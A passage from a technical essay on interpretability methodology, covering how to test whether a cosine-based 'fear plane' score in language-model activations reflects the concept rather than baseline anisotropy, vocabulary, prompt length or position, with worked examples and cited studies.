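The last model in the table was trained specifically to produce vectors for comparison by cosine. The other five are ordinary language models, the kind someone would build a contrast plane on.

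The baseline also changes with depth. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that cosines between words in Llama models jump in the second layer, fall back, stay fairly stable through the middle layers and usually rise again near the end. Some of the similarity can also come from the prompt format. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) leaves out the tokens of the system instruction and chat template when comparing questions, because identical instruction text would affect the cosines. It also normalises the cosines at each layer by the cosine between random pairs at that layer.

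Ethayarajh corrected each measured cosine by subtracting the average random-pair cosine. In his example, a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95, but two random words average 0.99, so the word's uses are less alike than random words are. The same correction would reduce the alignment score in the invented example from 0.26 to 0.02. This shows that 0.26 is unremarkable on that plane, but it doesn't give the 0.16 that the researcher gets by subtracting the vector μ itself.

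### A few entries can dominate the angle

The shared component is often concentrated in a few of the vector's entries. A cosine is a sum with one term for each entry. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens to find which entries the similarity came from. In the four language models tested, whose activation vectors have 768 entries, between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the total. In two late layers of XLNet, a single entry contributed more than 99% of it.

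In XLNet's final layer, that entry averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The vector formed by the other 767 entries therefore has a length of about 0.77 × √767 ≈ 21, which puts a typical activation about 7° from that entry's axis. If a plane lay at 45° to that axis, almost every token in almost every text would score about 0.7, the same as the truck sentence.

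A large entry that stayed constant would do little harm, because it would push all scores towards the same value and leave the differences between texts to the other entries. To check what drives the differences, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top contributor and measured how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In XLNet's final layer, the new cosines accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones. So one entry largely determined which tokens looked similar, as well as how similar they looked on average.

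These entries carried mostly mundane information. They responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text, and setting them to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. When a researcher takes the activation from the last token, a missing full stop might therefore change the score more than the presence of fear does.

Parupudi tested whether the dominant directions make cosine worse at predicting labels for pairs of sentences, such as ratings of how similar they are in meaning. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, deleting the ten leading principal components raised the average rank correlation between cosine and label from 0.324 to 0.417. Deleting ten random directions barely changed the correlation. In the other ten models, deleting the leading components made cosine slightly worse, because those components carried useful information.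 So it isn't safe to delete the leading components without checking what is in them.

### Centring

Centring, which replaces each activation h with h − μ, leaves the contrast direction as it was, since μ cancels there anyway. But it changes every score, and it can change the second axis. (It also makes the score depend on the norm of the original activation, which a bare cosine ignores.)

The choice of text for computing μ matters. Wybitul and colleagues averaged over 100 varied words, including "gondola" and "knowledge", and for images they computed a separate average from a plain grey picture. A researcher studying the last token of a chat prompt should likewise average over the last tokens of chat prompts, at the same layer.

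She should not use the contrast prompts themselves if one side has the concept and the other lacks it, because their average contains half of the concept component. In the invented example, subtracting that average would leave the text with the concept 5 units to one side of the origin and the concept-free text 5 units to the other. Both would score 0.08, even though their activations differ by 10 units.

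Centring also doesn't bring the concept-free score down to the chance level in a real model. The score reached 0 in the example only because the remainder was assumed to be perpendicular to the plane. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that subtracting the mean lowers the average cosine but doesn't change IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the dimensions.

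For centred activations of similar length, the average squared score is roughly the share of the total variance that lies in the plane:

average c² ≈ (variance along q₁ + variance along q₂) / total variance

If variance were equal in every direction, the plane's share of it would again be 2/d. But a plane containing the direction of the largest entry in Qwen2.5-7B's activations would hold at least 15% of the variance in Parupudi's data, and concept-free texts would have a root-mean-square score of at least 0.39. For GPT-2, the minimum would be 0.64. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same limitation when they compared cosines with human judgements of word similarity. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few entries still varied far more than the rest.

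### Whitening

Whitening also corrects for uneven variance. After centring, the researcher finds the principal components of ordinary activations and divides the coordinate along each one by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so any plane fixed in advance contains 2/d of the total variance, and the root-mean-square score returns to about 0.022 for d = 4096. If the original activations followed a multidimensional bell curve, the formula for the full distribution of scores would also hold. In practice, extreme scores may be more common than the formula predicts.

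The researcher also has to build her plane from whitened activations, and it may differ greatly from the plane built from raw ones. Suppose fear moves the activation by 6 units along an axis where ordinary text has a standard deviation of 10, and by 2 units along an axis where the standard deviation is 0.5. The raw contrast direction, (6, 2), points mainly along the first axis. Whitening divides each shift by its standard deviation, giving (0.6, 4), which points mainly along the second. Whitening therefore gives more weight to differences that are large relative to the usual variation, which seems closer to what a detector needs.

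A simpler version, standardisation, divides each of the original entries by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations between them. Timkey and van Schijndel found it the most consistent of the corrections they tried, with improvements in all but the early layers of BERT.

A more basic reason to doubt raw angles is that they can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models of the kind used to recommend films, which predict a user's choices from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Under one common training objective, multiplying one coordinate of every item vector by any nonzero number, and dividing the same coordinate of every user vector by that number, leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the cosines between items. For instance, the items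 (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), whose cosine is 0.8. In one special case, a permitted rescaling makes every pair of different items perpendicular.

Steck and colleagues proved this only for linear models, and another common training objective doesn't allow the same freedom. They expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems. Language models do have a version of this problem. Moving the fixed scaling factors in a normalisation step into the next set of weights would change the angles recorded at that point without changing the model's output. Whitening removes this ambiguity because it rescales each direction to a variance of 1, which cancels any earlier stretching of the axes.

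But whitening needs a lot of data. It divides by the activations' spread along every direction, so it can magnify noise where the spread is tiny and poorly estimated. With too few activations, the spread along some directions is 0 and whitening is impossible. Richards (2026) had planned to use a distance based on whitening in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, but had only 390 activations in 2,304 dimensions. After centring, 390 activations vary along at most 389 directions. The researcher's own 80 prompts would cover at most 79 directions out of 4,096, so she would have to estimate the spread from many thousands of ordinary texts instead.

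### Measuring the baseline with other texts

Whichever correction she chooses, the researcher can score a large collection of texts that don't involve fear, such as soup recipes, bus timetables and football reports, instead of relying on a formula. If she scores 10,000 of them using the same model, layer and token position, the tenth-highest score estimates the 99.9th percentile. The truck's score of 0.7 is unusual only if few of these texts score that high.

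*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) shows how much a measured baseline can differ from the one for random directions. The study looks for cases where one layer of a Llama model partly cancels what the previous layer added, and counts a case when the cosine between the two contributions is below −0.1. Cosines between random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations from 0. But when the study compared adjacent layers' contributions on different tokens, where no such cancelling should occur, the standard deviation was 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations from 0. On a bell curve, the probability of a cosine that low rises from less than one in a billion to more than one in a thousand. The spread was wider because the contributions clustered in roughly 500 to 800 of the 4,096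 dimensions.

### Measuring the baseline with other planes

The researcher can also score the same text on other planes. If the truck sentence scores 0.7 on her fear plane and much less on planes unrelated to fear, the choice of concept seems to matter.

Using completely random planes makes this comparison much too easy to pass. A fixed activation and a randomly oriented plane give the same distribution of scores as a fixed plane and a random activation. Any text therefore scores about 0.022 on random planes, however strongly the model's activations cluster. The concept-free text in the invented example scored 0.24 on its contrast plane because of the shared component. A score that high would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵³ on a random plane, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept is present.

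A matched random plane addresses this problem by sharing whatever property could raise the score even when the concept is absent. For example, it might capture the same share of the variance, or the projection of μ onto it might have the same length. Another option is to swap the fearful and calm labels in a random half of the contrast pairs and rebuild the plane. This removes the consistent difference between fear and calm while keeping the prompts and the procedure the same.

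Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) used a control of this kind in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, a study of whether concept directions carry over between languages. They derived directions for 27 concepts, such as male/female, from pairs of words. They whitened each direction, rotated it into another language's space, undid the whitening there and measured its cosine with the direction derived from that language's own words. According to a theory of concept geometry, whitening should help, provided it uses the variances of the model's unembedding vectors, which turn the final activation into scores for possible next tokens.

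The control kept the same list of variances but assigned them to random directions. If the theory were right, the real directions should have done better. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time with the real directions and 51.0% of the time with the random ones. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.95).

The control matched the real method, but this is less striking because the real method did no better than chance against plain rotation. The control is still a good model for testing an alignment score. If a fear plane separates texts well, but randomly oriented planes with the same variances separate them equally well, the separation doesn't come from fear.

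Acharya and colleagues also found a reason to match on variance. On average, concept directions lay disproportionately along low-variance directions. When directions were ranked from highest to lowest variance, those needed to account for half of a concept direction's squared length held 93% of the variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. Three of the 17 models showed no such gap. The pattern also appeared with linear probes and with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break an activation into a small number of active features. The researchers had suspected that averaging and subtracting might produce the pattern by cancelling whatever the paired words share.

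These variances were of the unembedding vectors, and those of activations may behave differently. If they behave the same way, a good contrast plane could capture less variance than a random one, and concept-free texts would then score below 0.022 on it after centring. Comparing it with unmatched planes could therefore make a useful plane look worse than it is.

Matching is sometimes impossible. Richards, an independent researcher, found this when he tested whether planes built from meaningful directions have a distinctive geometry in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. He measured holonomy, the amount by which a set of reference directions turns when carried around a small loop in the plane. Holonomy measures how curved the space is there, which is different from the angle between an activation and a plane, but the way he chose the planes to compare is relevant here.

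For each of 390 Wikipedia passages, he built three planes. The active-feature plane used two sparse-autoencoder features that were strongly active on that passage, the mixed-feature plane paired one active feature with an inactive one, and the random plane used two random directions. He suspected that holonomy might depend on in-plane magnitude, the length of the activation's component within a plane, so he adjusted the activations to make this magnitude equal across the three planes. He measured it by the effect that the plane's directions have on the model's next layer. He preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis before looking at the measurements.

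He predicted that active-feature planes would have more holonomy than mixed-feature planes, but they had about 26% less (a difference of −0.294 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from −0.440 to −0.149). He did not judge whether all three types of plane followed the predicted order, because the random planes' in-plane magnitudes were so low that their range overlapped too little with the others for a fair match. Such low magnitudes are roughly what the chance formula implies, since a random plane in 2,304 dimensions usually captures about 3% of an activation's length.

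Richards doesn't conclude that meaning reduces holonomy. His active-feature planes used the strongest available pair of features, so they differed from the mixed-feature planes in strength as well as in the number of active features. Matching the magnitudes also moved the activations to positions that the model might never produce by itself. In a later check, distortion in the carrying procedure accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between plane types. The result also comes from one layer of one model. He proposes a follow-up that compares the strongest pair of active features with another active pair. For the fear plane, the equivalent would be a comparison with a plane built in the same way from contrast pairs for another concept, such as hunger, with the same in-plane length on ordinary text.

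## Whether the score follows the words or the meaning

A fear plane might score higher than a hunger plane on frightening texts only because of their vocabulary. Frightening texts tend to contain words like "terrified", and so did the prompts used to build the fear plane. To test whether the score depends on words or meaning, the researcher needs frightening texts without such words, or texts that contain them but aren't frightening.

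### How words enter the plane

Suppose that the word "frightened" adds some vector w to the last token's activation wherever it occurs in a prompt, whatever the rest of the prompt means. If it occurs in a fraction p of the fearful prompts and a fraction q of the calm ones, the contrast direction contains

(p − q) w

If 30 of the 40 fearful prompts use the word and none of the calm ones do, d includes three quarters of w. The same formula applies to a template, such as ending the fearful prompts with an exclamation mark.

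Other features of the examples can affect the vector in the same way. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares emotion vectors built from short stories with vectors built from labelled pictures. Halfway through the layers of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both text and images, the picture-based vector for anger promoted words for a suit and for family roles. These words have little to do with anger and probably reflect who was in the pictures.

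When a known word distinguishes the two sides, researchers can sometimes subtract its effect. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The method subtracts from each activation the average for its side, then divides by that side's standard deviation. This removes much of the effect of the final word but keeps the difference between true and false answers, because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. The fear researcher can't do the same. One of her sides is fearful and the other is calm, so subtracting each side's average would leave no contrast direction. She has to balance the words when she writes the prompts instead.

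Farquhar and colleagues also showed that an irrelevant word can determine what a method finds when it searches a model's activations for knowledge without using labels. The best known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a probe to give a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1 and aren't both near one half. They proved that a probe can meet this requirement perfectly by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, even one unrelated to knowledge.

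Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods recovered the sentiment well. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Principal component analysis and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the final word instead, and so did CCS in many of its 50 runs. The sentiment was still visible in the activations, but it was less prominent than the final word.

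A more realistic version gave the opinion of a character called Alice, who thought each review positive or negative at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. (With a model trained to follow instructions, Alice had to repeat herself emphatically before the result was as clear.)

A contrast direction is less vulnerable to this because it uses labels. If the researcher added the two words at random to 40 fearful and 40 calm prompts, the proportion ending in "Banana" would typically differ by about 0.11 between the two groups, so only about a ninth of the difference between the words would remain in d. A second axis taken from principal components lacks this protection because it ignores the labels and follows whatever varies most.

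Matching the words within each pair might not stop the score from following the words. In one experiment, both halves of each pair ended in the same word, yet principal component analysis of their differences still found that word. Subtraction removes a shared word's effect only if the effect is the same on both activations, and here it evidently wasn't.

### Crossing the concept with its words

The decisive test compares four groups of texts, covering every combination of whether a text involves fear and whether it contains fear words. Each example in the table stands for many similar sentences, and the average scores are invented.

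| | Fear words | No fear words |
|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | "Something heavy was circling the tent, and Priya lay there terrified." 0.30 | "Something heavy was circling the tent, and Priya lay there holding her breath." 0.10 |
| **No fear** | "Priya lay in the tent, checking the spelling of 'terrified' for her crossword." 0.26 | "Priya lay in the tent, checking the spelling of 'rhubarb' for her crossword." 0.06 |

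The usual comparison is between frightening texts full of fear words and neutral texts without them. Here it shows a gap of 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24, which looks like a successful detector. The other two groups reveal where the gap comes from:

concept effect = ½ [(0.30 − 0.26) + (0.10 − 0.06)] = 0.04

word effect = ½ [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.26 − 0.06)] = 0.20

Five sixths of the gap in scores comes from the words rather than the meaning. A threshold of 0.18, halfway between the two groups in the usual comparison, would flag the average crossword sentence about "terrified" and miss the average sentence about someone holding her breath.

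A concept effect this small could still be statistically significant. Suppose scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.08 and each group has 50 texts. The standard error of the concept effect is 0.08/√50, or about 0.011, so an effect of 0.04 is about three and a half standard errors from zero. But if the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen fearful text would outscore a non-fearful text with the same kind of wording only 64% of the time. A text with fear words would outscore an equally fearful text without them 96% of the time. The researcher should therefore report the size of the concept effect relative to the spread of scores, as well as whether it differs from zero.

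She should also look at all four averages, because the two effects don't always add up. If the scores were 0.30 for the top-left group and 0.06 for the other three, both effects would be 0.12. Crosswords would correctly score low, but so would all text that implies fear without spelling it out.

The texts without fear should be neutral rather than calm, since fear and calm are opposite poles and the alignment score does not distinguish between them. In the crossword group, a sentence about the word "terrified" could lead the model to represent fear as a topic. Whether a high score there is a false positive depends on which sense of "present" the researcher chose at the start.

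The same crossing can also improve the plane. If fear words occur equally often on both sides of the contrast pairs, p − q is zero. The contrast direction then no longer contains w, provided the words have the same effect in both kinds of prompt.

### Control tasks

The two-by-two design tests only the words that the researcher thought of. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more general measure of how well a probe could do by recognising words. They studied probes that predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The part-of-speech task used 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag the same in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its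 tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score nearly the same on the real task, but the unrestricted neural network could memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo's activations organise words by part of speech.

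Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first and second layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. A researcher who chooses the layer that best separates her fearful and calm prompts could be choosing the layer where their vocabulary is easiest to read.

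*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether control accuracy measures only the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

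A more serious problem is that a contrast plane could easily pass the selectivity test while responding only to fear words. A plane made from two averages can't memorise thousands of arbitrary tags, so it would probably do badly on a control task and look very selective. But it could detect fear words without memorising each one if "terrified", "scared" and "dread" push the activation in similar directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That conclusion is too strong if the question is whether the property is fear or fear vocabulary.

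A control works better when it tests a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes after shuffling the success labels among states at the same position. At the layers in its main analysis, all 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

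The fear researcher could shuffle her labels among texts that contain the same fear words and rebuild the plane from the shuffled labels. The new plane would keep any link between words and labels but lose whatever else distinguished the fearful texts. If it separated new texts as well as the original plane did, the words alone could explain the original plane's success.

### What word counts can do

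Another check is to compare a probe with a program that does the same task without a language model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, made this comparison for detectors of harmful prompts. Their probes used the last token's activation in the last layer of models such as Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the probes were consistently more than 98% accurate.

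They then trained naive Bayes classifiers on the same data. These classifiers count how often each word, or each run of two or three words, appears in harmful and harmless prompts. They score a new prompt by adding up the evidence from each word or run, as if each were independent of the others. With single words and pairs, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was above 95% for most combinations of datasets.

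Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the probes may rely on surface patterns too. Two methods can reach the same answers in different ways, so the comparison alone doesn't establish this. It does show that accuracy on these datasets can't distinguish a probe that responds to meaning from one that relies on surface patterns. When counting words gets 95% of the answers right, a probe's 98% is weak evidence that the probe responds to meaning. For the same reason, the researcher shouldn't test her plane on held-out fearful and calm prompts that a word counter can separate.

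### Removing the concept's words

One response is to remove fear words from the prompts. Sofroniew and colleagues did something like this when they tested their emotion vectors on 12 messages to Claude Sonnet 4.5 that each evoked an emotion without naming it. In the message for "afraid", someone is breaking into the user's flat and the user's phone is nearly dead. The researchers measured the cosine between each emotion vector and the activation at the last token before the model's reply. The cosine tended to be high when the vector's emotion was the one the message was meant to evoke.

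This cosine is close to an alignment score, except that it measures the angle to a line and keeps the sign. The result rules out a vector that responds only to the names of emotions. But the "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, including those about anger and fear. Sofroniew and colleagues link this to the model's tendency to reply with empathy. So the cosine at that token partly reflects the reply the model is about to give.

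Much smaller models can also pass a test that contains no emotion words. An informal replication on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, built a fear direction from 40 pairs of situations, such as being alone in a parking garage at midnight versus at home at sunset. On ten held-out pairs, the scores for frightening and calm prompts didn't overlap at any of the 12 layers. The average gap was only 1.5 to 1.9 standard deviations, which would usually leave some overlap in a larger sample. The frightening prompts also shared features other than fear, including unusual places and physical threat.

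*Do LLMs “Feel”?* makes a stronger claim for this kind of design. Its input texts contain no emotion words, and it concludes that when the model is guided to express different emotions, differences in activations can only come from the model's emotion mechanism. This doesn't follow if the inputs differ in other vocabulary. For example, a text about being alone in a parking garage at midnight may contain no emotion words, but "midnight" and "alone" appear in many frightening stories.

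Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much these associations can capture. He used static word embeddings such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". To represent a story, he averaged the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

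Sofroniew and colleagues told the model that wrote their stories never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. Their stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used a replication in which another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote stories under the same instruction. Removing 493 texts, nearly all because they named an emotion, left 709 stories about 12 emotions. He then built a direction for each emotion by subtracting averages, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had, and tested it on stories about new topics.

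| Method | AUC, one emotion against the rest | Correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from the stories' word vectors | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Directions from the emotion's name alone | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Chance | 0.50 | 8% |

AUC is another name for AUROC. The second row uses no stories to build the direction. The fixed vector for a word such as "afraid" already points partly towards the vocabulary of frightening stories.

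The result also holds for Reddit comments, which were not written to avoid emotion words. On a collection labeled for 27 emotions, the averaged vectors reached an AUC of 0.79–0.82. When Barenholtz removed every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form (about a quarter of the comments), the AUC fell by only about 0.01. A test without emotion words is therefore much weaker than it looks, because most of the signal was in other words.

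Barenholtz's emotion experiment shows that good performance on such stories, even on new topics, is possible without any processing of how the words fit together. It doesn't show that Claude's emotion vectors are only averages of word associations, since Barenholtz didn't test Claude and describes the experiment as a conceptual replication.

His work on pain shows more clearly what a language model adds, because static vectors and language models were tested on the same sentences. Tagliabue and colleagues had found a direction that separates descriptions of pain from matched controls in 25 open models. On their main set, a keyword baseline had an AUC of 0.73, static vectors reached 0.85–0.88 and the language models reached 0.91–1.00, though the language models' figures are inflated because they come from the best of many layers. The difference was larger when pain was compared with intense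 positive experiences. Static vectors reached only 0.66–0.71, whereas the language models reportedly separated the two in every case. The fear researcher could use the same kind of control by including descriptions of excitement, such as a rollercoaster ride or a last-minute goal.

Barenholtz recommends reporting the static baseline for every result of this kind, along with the size and nature of the model's advantage. The baseline takes little compute and doesn't require access to the model.

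He also fitted a linear map that predicts a model's activations for place names from the static vectors, then subtracted the predicted part. In Llama-2-7B this removed a third or less of the activations' variance, but the share of variation in latitude and longitude that a probe could explain fell from 88% to 27–39%. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference.

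The researcher could rebuild her fear plane from what remains after this subtraction. Good separation would then be evidence that the plane responds to more than a linear combination of word associations. Poor separation would be harder to interpret. Frightening situations and frightening words occur together in ordinary text, so the subtraction could also remove some of the model's information about the situation.

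### Changing the meaning while keeping the words

If a score changes when the words stay almost the same, associations between single words can't explain the change. Negation can be used to test this, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, built a dataset of 1,250 statements in which each harmful claim and its safe counterpart differ by negation. "Not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so the word alone is a poor guide to which statements are harmful.

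Because of this balance, a score that adds a fixed amount for each word can rank only about 53% of the pairs correctly. Inserting "not" always changes such a score by the same amount. If that change lowers the score for harm, the score ranks the pairs correctly when "not" makes a claim safe and incorrectly when it makes a claim harmful.

Sadiekh and colleagues trained CCS probes on 16 models. To measure how well each probe distinguished a statement from its opposite, they added "Yes" or "No" to both and computed a contradiction index:

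CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

Each p is the probability the probe assigns to that version. The index is high when both probabilities are high or both are low, and 0 when the probe separates the two claims perfectly.

Two comparisons tested whether the score follows the words or the meaning. The first compared negated pairs with a mixed set that also included pairs with different wording, such as a claim that women are too emotional to lead and a claim that women lead well in many fields. The second replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which kept the sentence structure but removed the contrast in meaning. For models with at least 2 billion parameters, the contradiction index differed by only 0.073 on average between the negated and mixed sets, but by 0.322 between the sets with and without "not".

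This is good evidence that the larger models' activations reflect how "not" combines with the rest of a sentence, but the analysis included only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate. In the larger models, 52% of layers reached that accuracy on the negated and mixed sets, and 28% reached 75%. In the smaller models, only 19% and 1.6% did, and replacing "not" made little difference. Some of the change could also come from "ttt" being strange text. Sadiekh and colleagues tried other random tokens, but a real word that doesn't change the meaning, such as "indeed", would be a better substitute.

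The researcher could write a similar set for fear. In half the pairs, adding "not" would remove the danger ("The dog was loose", "The dog was not loose"), and in the other half, adding "not" would create danger ("The rope was tied", "The rope was not tied"). She would have to use the signed coordinate along the contrast direction rather than the alignment score.

Changing the order of the words is a stricter test than adding a word, because both sentences then contain the same words. An example is "The climber checked the rope and then let go of the ledge" and "The climber let go of the ledge and then checked the rope". Only the second is alarming, because the climber lets go before checking the rope. The two sentences have identical averaged word vectors, so any difference in score must come from the order. Measuring both scores at the final full stop keeps the last token the same, since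 the last words are "ledge" in one sentence and "rope" in the other.

Changing only a number also keeps the wording nearly constant. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", again measuring at the last token before the reply. According to Anthropic's summary, the "afraid" vector became increasingly active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, while "calm" fell. In the version with the cheerful user, the late layers responded to the dose, but the early layers showed no clear difference at the digit that changed.

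The dose test is the best evidence that an emotion direction can follow meaning. No list of fear words could produce the result, and Barenholtz agrees that his averaged vectors can't test it. The vector might still be responding to large numbers, which the researcher can check with messages in which a larger number is harmless, such as walking 1,000 or 8,000 steps. Or the model might have learned from its training text that this drug at this dose goes with alarm. That would still be an association, but between a whole situation and an emotion, which is close to what most people would mean by recognising that the situation is frightening.

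To use the vector as a detector, she also needs to compare how much the dose raises the score with how much the word "terrified" raises it. A vector can respond to meaning and still respond far more to vocabulary, as the plane in the two-by-two example did.

Sofroniew and colleagues' test with a married couple is less decisive about meaning. The user says that the marriage has been going either well or badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. On the shared words, early layers showed little difference between the versions, but late layers kept a substantial one. The late activations therefore reflect context. But the words that differed were "good" and "hard", which have emotional associations, so the late layers might be carrying forward the tone of a single word. A high score on a neutral sentence could then come from a word several sentences earlier.

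### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase test changes the words but keeps the meaning. If the score follows the meaning, it should be similar for "Priya was terrified" and "Priya's legs would not hold her". The paraphrases need to avoid the vocabulary of fear. Replacing "terrified" with "scared stiff" tests very little, because "scared" belongs to that vocabulary too.

A stable score isn't enough to establish that the score follows meaning, however, because Barenholtz's results show that word associations can persist through this kind of rewriting. The researcher should also run a word-vector baseline on the paraphrases. If the baseline's ranking changes as little as the plane's does, the paraphrases haven't separated words from meaning.

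Translation seems to be a more demanding test, since a sentence and its translation may share no words. It would detect a plane that depended on particular English tokens, but it could miss one that responded to vocabulary in several languages. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, the story-based anger vector for Qwen3-VL promoted "angrily" and the Chinese words for "anger" and "insult". A plane like this could give a Chinese translation a high score because it contains Chinese anger words, so the researcher would learn more by translating all four groups of the two-by-two design, including the crossword puzzles, than by translating only her frightening stories.

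## How prompt length and vector norm change the score

Removing fear words from a text often makes it longer. "Priya was terrified" is a few tokens long, but a paraphrase with footsteps outside the tent, a dead torch and a zip that won't move might take fifty. A researcher who tries to separate fear from its vocabulary can therefore change the text's length as well, and the alignment score may respond to the length whether or not it responds to fear. The norm of the activation vector, which is separate from the length of the text, can also change the score.

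### Length differences between the contrast prompts

An activation depends partly on how far into the text its token is. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) writes the activation at position t of text c as a sum of four parts:

h = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions at that layer. The positional part, pos_t, is the average over texts at position t, minus μ. The context part, ctx_c, is the average over positions within text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains.

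Suppose each fearful prompt has 30 tokens and each calm one has 20, and the researcher reads the last token. Her contrast direction is then

d = (difference due to fear) + pos₃₀ − pos₂₀

The positional difference recurs in every pair, like the sleeping calm campers, so it stays in d. If fear moves the activation by 10 units and the change of position moves it by 4 units in a perpendicular direction, d points 22° away from the direction of fear. The in-plane length of a neutral text's activation can then rise or fall just because the text is long.

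The two sides of a contrast can easily differ in length when their prompts come from different sources. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, compared exam-style questions with messages from ordinary users to see whether probes can detect when someone is testing a model. The questions had a median length of 248 characters, and the messages 113.

Models can represent length quite precisely. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track the number of characters since the last line break, which in a one-line prompt is the length of the prompt so far. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 accounted for 98.5% of the variation in this count (R² = 0.985).

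However, the activations represent the count in several dimensions, not along a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance among these averages. (Most of the variance among individual activations may have nothing to do with length.) Within the six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve. Averages for nearby counts point in similar directions. As the counts get further apart, the cosine between their averages becomes negative, then positive again.

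If a contrast plane captured the difference in length between 60- and 90-character texts, adding words to a text could raise its score, then lower it, then raise it again. A linear correction for length would remove only part of this effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses the count. Removing the low-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's component for a count of 42 with the component for another count changed where the model broke the line. Their results come from early layers of one model reading fixed-width text, so the researcher can't use them to estimate how much a fear plane in a middle layer reflects length. But they show that length can be easy to read from activations even where it hardly affects the next word.

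### The token where the activation is read

Matching the lengths of the contrast prompts prevents differences in position from affecting the plane, but the texts the researcher later scores will still vary in length. If she always reads the activation at the last token, that token might be at position 12 in one text and position 300 in another, with much more context before it.

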